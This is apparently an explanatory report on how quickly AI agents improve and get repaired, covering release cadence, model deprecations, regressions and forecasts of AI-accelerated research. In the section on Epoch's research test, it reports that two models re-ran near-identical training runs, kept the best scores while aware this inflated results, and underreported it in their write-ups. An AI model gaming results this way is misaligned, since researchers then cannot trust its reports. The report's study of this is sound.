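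Relying on an agent takes more preparation than trying one. The shop's refund agent needs access to the order system, a spending limit and accurate records, and the shop needs staff who can take over when the agent fails. Tottenham Hotspur, an English football club, spent about two years combining its customer records and replacing separate systems before it introduced an agent to answer supporters' questions. In five of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent was limited in what it could do or where the company could use it because older systems, with their existing security rules, were hard to connect to.

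In Britain, the number of businesses using AI has grown much faster than how extensively they use it. Between September 2023 and June 2026, the share of businesses using AI nearly tripled, from about 12% to 35%, but the average number of AI technologies each of them used rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. Just 10% of the businesses using AI described their use as extensive. Counting technologies is a crude measure, as the Office for National Statistics acknowledges, because a company might depend heavily on a single one.

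Companies that pay for AI show signs of deeper use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) examines records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for large organisations, up to March 2026. Use grew both because new companies joined and because existing customers used it more. But companies differed widely in how fast and how broadly they adopted it, and Chatterji and colleagues conclude that they were still learning how to fit it into their work.

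Easy access also makes agents easy to abandon. A shop that switched on an agent in its existing software can switch it off the same day if it still has the clerks who used to handle refunds. Otherwise, it has to hire and train replacements, as Klarna found.

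## How fast faults are fixed and new versions arrive

A shop that keeps its refund agent will want it to make fewer mistakes over time, which depends on how quickly someone can correct them. Iteration speed has three parts: the time between versions, the time from finding a fault to having a dependable fix, and the work each change requires of the user. A product can do well on one and badly on another. For example, if a supplier releases a new model every month, its customers may spend much of that month checking that their agents still work.

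### How software teams measure their speed

Teams that write ordinary software often use measures from DORA, a research programme that published its first study in 2014. *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) lists the five current measures. The last column shows how each one applies to the shop.

| Measure | What it records | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes | Updates to the instructions, tools or model each month |
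| Change lead time | Time from submitting a change to the code store to running it in live use | Time from a reworded instruction to the first customer it affects |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that cause a failure in live use | Share of updates after which refunds go wrong |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from such a release | Time to get refunds working again |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned bug fixes | Share of updates that only correct earlier ones |

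DORA found by 2015 that the teams releasing fastest also tended to have the most stable software, although many people had assumed that speed reduced stability. In 2023 it limited its measure of recovery time to failures caused by a change, so a power cut at a data centre no longer counts, and in 2024 it added the rework rate as a measure.

The DORA measures miss two things that matter for agents. Lead time starts once an engineer has written the change, so it leaves out the time spent finding the cause, which can be the slowest part of repairing an agent. The measures also describe the team that makes the software, but the shop did not make its model and has to retest when the supplier replaces it. DORA's finding about fast teams may therefore not apply to a company whose supplier decides when the model changes.

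### Sixteen releases in sixteen months

The table below tracks the leading general-purpose model that OpenAI and Anthropic each offered to all customers. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and Anthropic's *Release notes*. The last two come from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's dates are for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model.

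| OpenAI model | Release | Days since last | Anthropic model | Release | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
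| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 76 | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 |
| **Average** | | **67** | | | **66** |

Both companies released a new leading model about every nine and a half weeks. This interval depends somewhat on which models are counted. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model from September 2025, as the best in the world for agents, and including it would lower Anthropic's average to 58 days. Across all model sizes, Anthropic had 16 launches in the period, or about one a month.

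Releases have not clearly become more frequent. OpenAI's first four intervals between releases averaged 65 days, and its last three averaged 69. Anthropic's average fell from 74 days to 55, but only because Fable 5, the first model in a new and larger line, came out 12 days after Opus 4.8.

A typical release is also a moderate step. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about half in 66 days. Some releases mainly cut the price. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. It reported that Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. Cheaper models can still make an agent more dependable, because a shop can afford to have a second model check each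 refund.

### Release cycles in the earlier waves

Older software could also change quickly. XCON had about 60 rule changes a week by 1987, so it might compare well with a modern agent on deployment frequency alone. An RPA robot's maintainer could often re-record a broken step as soon as someone noticed it. Siri was slower. Adding some new phrases could take six weeks, about two thirds of the average time between leading models today.

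These figures describe different kinds of change, so they cannot show that one wave had a faster release cycle than another. The waves differ more in how much a single change could improve. Sixty new or altered rules made XCON better at configuring particular computers, and six weeks of work on Siri's database added certain phrases.

### One model behind many products

A new version of a language model can improve many products at once because they all send text to the model and act on the text it returns. The shop's refund agent, a travel company's booking agent and a programmer's coding agent may have different tools and instructions but use the same model. If a new version is better at noticing that a tool has returned an error, all three may improve without any work specific to refunds, travel or code. Switching a product to the new version can be as simple as changing the model's name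 in a setting.

Developers often switch their own products to a new model on the day it comes out. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 the default in its browser extension when it launched the model, and did the same with Claude Haiku 4.5 two weeks later. Its Excel add-in began using Opus 4.6 the day that model came out. Other companies' products can get new models too. 9to5Mac reports that Apple's 2025 operating systems switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 for ChatGPT requests, which included questions passed on by Siri, help with writing, and questions about what was on the screen or in front of the camera.

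Older programs had to be improved one application at a time. A better inference engine would not have changed any expert system's rules. Adding a refund category to one company's chatbot did not improve another's, and a developer had to repair each software robot's recorded clicks separately.

Faults spread in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 with a bug in how they encoded images, which made them worse at understanding pictures. It affected visual tasks in both the API and Codex, including those done by agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. OpenAI fixed the bug three days later. A similar but smaller bug in GPT-5.4 had lasted eight days from the model's release.

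Both bugs were fixed quickly, and customers did not have to install anything. But the bugs affected how images were converted into a form the model could use, and engineers can probably fix such problems much as they would in other software. The fixes are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a developer can correct bad judgment that a model learned in training.

### One fault, three repairs

Suppose the shop deducts $5 for return postage unless an item arrived damaged, and it discovers that it has also been deducting the $5 from some customers whose items were damaged.

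In an expert system, the knowledge engineer would find a rule such as "if the customer returns an item, deduct $5" and add the condition "and the item was not damaged". Two tests, one with a damaged item and one without, would confirm the change. The whole repair might take an hour. A clerk would still have to enter whether the item was damaged.

An agent has to work out the reason for a return from the customer's message, which might say only that "the lid won't close", and then apply the right postage charge. The shop's engineers can change the harness so that the model no longer has to choose the charge. They rebuild the return tool so that the agent must give a reason for the return, and ordinary code calculates the postage from that reason. Once they have tested the tool, the agent can no longer charge $5 postage for an item it has reported as damaged. This change could be finished within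 a day.

But the agent may still read "the lid won't close" as a change of mind. The engineers can add that sentence to the instructions as an example of damage, which will probably help with complaints about lids. The next customer may instead write that the bottle "wobbles" or "came with a bit missing". Adding an example takes little work, but the engineers cannot list every way to describe a broken bottle, and they have to repeat their tests to see whether the instructions work.

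If the model often misunderstands indirect complaints, only a change to the model will remove the cause. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, not from a written rule about damage, and the same numbers affect how it reads contracts and writes code. The developer has to train it on more examples of indirect complaints, check that it has not become worse at other work, and release a new version. At the average pace, the next version would arrive in about two months, and it might not contain the repair. If it did, the shop's agent and every other agent using the model might also understand complaints that nobody at the shop had thought of.

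Some customers have been able to fine-tune a model themselves, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for self-service fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training after 6 January 2027. A shop that uses OpenAI's models will then have to rely mainly on instructions and tools.

### New versions that make something worse

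A new model can cause regressions, meaning that it breaks things that used to work, even if it is better on average. For example, an instruction to "always double-check the order number" that prevented mistakes with one model might lead its successor to look up the same order five times.

Changes to default settings can have similar effects. By default, GPT-5 used medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 used no reasoning, and GPT-5.5 used medium effort again. A company that never changed the setting would have seen its agent's behaviour change twice.

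Good test scores do not rule out such problems. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, describes early testers who found that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing a task or gave confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience of using the models could be better. A handful of early reviews cannot show how common the faults were, but a loop can waste an hour of a user's time without showing up in an average score.

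Detecting a small regression also takes many test runs, whereas the engineer who changed one postage rule in the expert system needed only two tests. Suppose the shop's old model handles 95% of requests correctly and the new one 93%. At 10,000 requests a month, switching would cause 200 more mistakes each month. If the test runs are independent, the shop needs about 2,200 on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It can reduce that number by testing both versions on the same requests, and it can run many tests at once, so the main cost is money, not time.

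A company can avoid unexpected changes for a while by choosing a fixed version of a model. OpenAI also offers a model name, "chat-latest", that always refers to the newest model in ChatGPT. That model changed four times between late May and early October 2026. Anyone using "chat-latest" gets both improvements and regressions automatically. For live products, OpenAI recommends using its named models instead.

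### Old versions that disappear

A fixed version does not last long. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company has historically announced the retirement of most models about a year after their release, to free capacity for new ones. Requests to a retired model fail.

| Model | Release | Notice of withdrawal | Withdrawal date | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
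| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | Over 16 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models, although it gave users of GPT-4o only three. Preview models can be retired with about two weeks' notice. A buyer who wants a frozen, certified agent can therefore keep it for little more than a year on these suppliers' standard services. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep an old model longer.

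Access to a model can also stop suddenly. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, and restored it on 1 July. A company that had already moved its agent to Fable 5 would have needed another model for those 19 days.

Replacing a withdrawn model takes work even when the replacement is better. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make's automation platform that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Users had to find the affected steps and choose a new model for each. An RPA robot can similarly stop working when another company moves a button, but Make's users had advance warning and an official replacement.

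Sometimes the surrounding code has to change as well. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through OpenAI's newer interface, so some customers had to switch interfaces before they could use the model for an agent. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's recent models accept a custom sampling temperature, and Anthropic's latest interface returns an error if a program tries to set one. A company that had lowered the temperature to make its agent more consistent can no longer do so with these models.

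Developers also withdraw the tools for building agents. OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a visual editor for agent workflows, in October 2025. Eight months later it announced that the product would close on 30 November 2026. Its service for testing models and agents would close the same day, so customers had to move their tests to another product while preparing to replace GPT-5.

This is normal for a young technology, and the replacement for a withdrawn model is usually better. But a shop with a single refund agent has to find staff time to switch models at least about once a year, even if its agent had no fault.

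### What developers struggle with

Most agents depend on outside code as well as an outside model. Many developers use a framework, a ready-made toolkit for building a harness. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,575 agent projects on GitHub and 8,710 discussions among their developers. Problems with ending a task, such as endless loops, accounted for 25.6% of reported difficulties. Another 25% concerned performance, including agents that lost track of earlier conversation, and 14% concerned tools.

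Version conflicts affected more than 23% of the projects. Typically, a change to a framework or one of its dependencies stopped the agent from running. Combining several frameworks had become the most common way to build an agent, which gives developers more versions to keep compatible. Wang and colleagues also found that two of the most established frameworks, LangChain and AutoGen, were the hardest to maintain.

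People start discussions when something goes wrong, so these percentages show which problems developers had rather than how often agents failed. The data end in July 2025, before any of the models in the release table came out. Some faults may have become rarer since then, though the loops and early stopping that testers reported in GPT-6.2 belong to the largest category in the study.

A more recent survey suggests that many users still run into faults every day. In April and May, Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) surveyed 554 engineers and managers who use agents. About 81% used agents every day, and 41%, or roughly half of the daily users, ran into problems at least daily. Respondents named keeping track of an agent's progress and debugging as the two biggest obstacles to using agents more. Temporal sells software that keeps track of long-running processes, so it had an interest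 in the first answer. Even so, nine in ten respondents reported that agents had improved their productivity.

Debugging is hard partly because a wrong answer can have several causes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Anthropic's research agent, in which a lead agent sends others to search for information. Users complained that it missed facts that were easy to find. The engineers could not tell whether the agents had searched for the wrong words, chosen poor sources or received errors from a tool. They had to add software that recorded each step before they could correct the causes. DORA's lead time would have excluded all the time spent finding those causes.

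Releasing the corrected version was awkward too, because some agents were always in the middle of a long task. The engineers kept both versions running and gradually moved users to the new one. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, also releases new instructions for its customer-service agents in stages, after numbering and testing each version. Before changing models, it measures how the agents perform with the new one.

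It is less clear how well such routines work. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents, which contained 517 methods or other contributions that researchers had directly evaluated. Only 37 of these had evidence from real engineering work or continuing operation. The evidence for the rest came mostly from controlled tests. Such tests can show that a repair method works on prepared faults, but not whether the repairs still work after the next change of model.

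A four-month trial of a testing tool called AgentEval provides one of the few records of faults over time. The tool raised 23 alerts about possible regressions. Eight were real, 12 were borderline and three were false alarms, and the developers made 14 changes in response to the tests' findings. For the borderline alerts, more than half of the total, someone had to decide whether the agent had become worse or had only varied as agents normally do. The trial did not establish how much time the tool saved, because the developers had measured their investigations differently before it began.

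## The case for rapid improvement in the next few years

Frequent new versions help a shop most if each one is much better than the last. The case that agents will improve rapidly over the next few years has four premises:

1. Agents' measured ability has kept growing at its earlier rate or faster.
2. The inputs to that growth, mainly computing power and better training methods, will keep increasing.
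3. AI now speeds up its own development.
4. Progress on measured tasks carries over to useful work.

If the last of these premises were false and the others true, agents would get better at tests but not at practical work such as handling refunds. Progress could stay fast even if AI did not speed up its own development, but some forecasters expect progress to become faster still mainly because they think AI will do so.

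### A steeper trend or a single jump

METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has also risen faster since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. The score was above the trend for earlier reasoning models, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

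A single large jump in scores can be mistaken for a faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggests the model's high score may have come from an unusually large amount of computing power. In that case, progress would slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. Anthropic may also tune its models to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate their scores.

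Later models make a single jump less likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at the old rate. But the company's unreleased models have continued the faster rate, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Those scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, so they do not remove the concern about tuning. Fable 5.2's record is better evidence on that point because Epoch calculated it.

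Faster progress has also made the trend harder to follow, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of METR's November update. A model that already scores close to the maximum on a test can't raise its score much, so scores could level off while ability keeps growing.

### More chips, and the limits of reinforcement learning

Training a model takes computing power, and so does every call an agent makes to it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

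The total computing power of all AI chips has grown faster than that, about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But if quarterly sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips will always make up most of the total. This seems to be happening already, as Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in total computing power at 2.6 times.

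The 4.6 in Li's title is the growth in capacity to run agents. It is higher because newer chips have improved more at running language models than their raw speed suggests. Epoch expects this growth to slow. Even the current pace may not be enough. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, developers may have to raise prices, limit use or take chips away from research. So far, the price of a given level of performance has been falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology, according to research Stewart summarised in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

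The leading developers have also increased their spending faster than the chip supply has grown. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. A company can grow its computing faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which it cannot do indefinitely.

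Another objection is that reinforcement learning, which probably produced much of the recent progress, will be harder to expand than it was at first. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing power for reinforcement learning and 99 for the rest of training. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 100 units to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total computing power used for training.

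For this reason, some forecasters predicted in early 2026 that the doubling time would return to about seven months by 2027. If the time horizon is 40 hours in late 2026, two more years of doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 4,000 hours, or two working years. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 430 hours, or 11 working weeks.

METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, but the prediction covers another year. Supporters of rapid progress can also reply that reinforcement learning was an unexpected way to get more ability from a modest amount of computing power, and that researchers may find others. The likelihood of that depends partly on whether AI is already helping with the search.

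### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave it access that METR called unprecedented. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither asked to try those models nor was given the chance.

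METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous. Its published calculations use Anthropic's version of the ECI and give a wide range of results:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
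| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 come from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better reflects the uncertainty in the benchmark evidence. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later speed-up look too large.

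METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

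Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

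METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Some evidence suggests that METR reached its own conclusions. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the same report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

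### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the speed of researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the removed evidence.

She starts from the fact that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to reach four units a year while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before.

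Finding better methods also takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and uses a standard economic formula in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments grows only at its old rate, researchers have to work nine times as fast to make discoveries three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster.

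The result is close to the average estimate in informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR considered these polls very loose evidence. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), participants thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR expected the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, since people may spend the extra time on less important tasks.

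Another estimate uses the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

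Other experts had expected much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in response to an Anthropic survey, calls even a fourfold speed-up of employees' work very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's higher estimate could mean that AI research changed quickly in 2026, or the estimate could be too high.

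Cotra's calculation is very sensitive to that estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, which is the figure for models from all developers, then methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers would have to work a little over three times as fast. That is much closer to what people reported in METR's survey.

### Epoch's test of unaided research

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a research project without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, without internet access, and had to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen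 it.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the existing method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that improvement, but its technique made training much slower. It achieved 15% when training times were equal and improvements that broke the task's rules were excluded. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

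Both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their records show they recognised that this would inflate their results. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the extra runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which would use up some of the time an agent was supposed to save.

By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published result, so the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

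An agent can speed up researchers without being able to replace them, so the test result can be consistent with METR's assessment. An agent that implements an idea in an afternoon instead of two days helps a person who knows which ideas are worth trying. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

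Epoch's standard was also demanding, because Epoch chose a human invention that had already succeeded. Many human researchers who set out to invent a training method would not find one as good. The test has covered only one invention so far, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are months older than the best models now in use.

The test still matters for predictions that the speed-up will keep growing. Suppose a project takes five days of writing code and five days of choosing experiments and waiting for results. Agents that write the code instantly would only double the project's speed. To speed it up further, they would have to choose better experiments or reduce the number needed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so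 this conclusion is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Whether measured progress becomes useful work

Agents can be improving at both well-specified tasks and ordinary work even though they do much worse at the work than their scores on the tasks suggest. None met Epoch's standard for employees in Hong's November test, but the best agent's score on paid freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. According to an Anthropic figure reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

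Customers' spending is another sign that agents do useful work. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. Companies would probably not keep increasing their spending this fast if agents were useful only in tests.

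However, the rising growth rate does not show that growth has sped up at either of the main companies. Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company started with revenue of $10 billion that tripled every year, and another with $1 billion that grew tenfold every year, their combined revenue would grow 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

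Revenue also rises when more customers buy the same product, so it is only indirect evidence that agents are improving. It is good evidence that many buyers find agents worth paying for, but those buyers may be paying for help with work that a person still checks.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the best time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

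Her second forecast may have been too high. The "working week" reported in November is about 40 hours, at the top of the range she first forecast in January. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and even newer models have come out, but that first forecast now looks less mistaken than it did in February.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made enough specific predictions for a broader check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August 2026 they and a colleague had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. They were grading their own work, and the result depended on the method, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% in the first assessment.

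| Milestone | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| $500 billion valuation for a leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI | About April 2027 | November 2026, if METR's estimate is right |

At the end of 2025, events were behind the scenario on measures including the speed-up from AI. METR's assessment put the speed-up five months ahead, which is the main reason the AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts.

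### The AI Futures Project's latest dates

During 2026, the group had already moved its forecast for an "automated coder" to earlier dates. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) listed faster growth in time horizons and the performance of Opus 4.6 among the reasons for the change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave new dates for the same milestone.

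*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecast, which is for a more advanced milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
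| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November forecast unanimously predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

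Several methods support these dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives 2027, and extending the speed-ups that workers report gives mid-2028. The group also ran its computer model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

This last method depends entirely on METR's estimate. Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave such a large speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. If the true figure is lower than METR's estimate, the group has kept the wrong runs. The other methods provide only a partial check because several of them also use data from Anthropic or workers' reports of their own productivity. The forecasts are a serious warning from people who have thought carefully about the question, but their agreement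 is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate data.

### What the earlier waves lacked

Forecasters also predicted rapid growth for expert systems, and the prediction of $810 million in revenue for 1990 proved far too high. Whether that error counts against the forecasts for agents depends on which of the four premises applied to expert systems.

Earlier software had no real equivalent of AI's role in speeding up its own development. XCON could not write its own rules, and process-automation robots could not build their successors. Facebook's M came closest, because its software was supposed to learn from the contractors' work, but the software never took over most of the requests.

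Developers of language models can use more computing power to train a model that is better at many tasks at once. Older programs did not become more capable just because computing power grew. Computers improved quickly in the 1980s, but a faster machine only applied XCON's rules faster. People who could write and maintain those rules were scarce, and DEC needed about a year to train them.

The older software had no comparable record of growth in general ability either. XCON grew from 250 rules to 6,200, but all of them concerned DEC's computers. Sales of expert systems and robots rose for years, but higher sales are not evidence that the programs could do new kinds of work.

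By contrast, buyers of earlier software assumed that a program that passed its tests would also work well in daily use, and they were often disappointed. XCON, for example, passed its test in 1979, but the following year factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders.

The history of older software is therefore weak evidence that agents' abilities will soon stop growing, because expert systems and robots had no similar way to keep improving. It is better evidence of how far measured ability carries over to ordinary work. The most dramatic forecasts are also hard to judge, because no earlier software shows how long such a speed-up lasts once AI contributes to its own development.

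## The case that dependable agents will take longer

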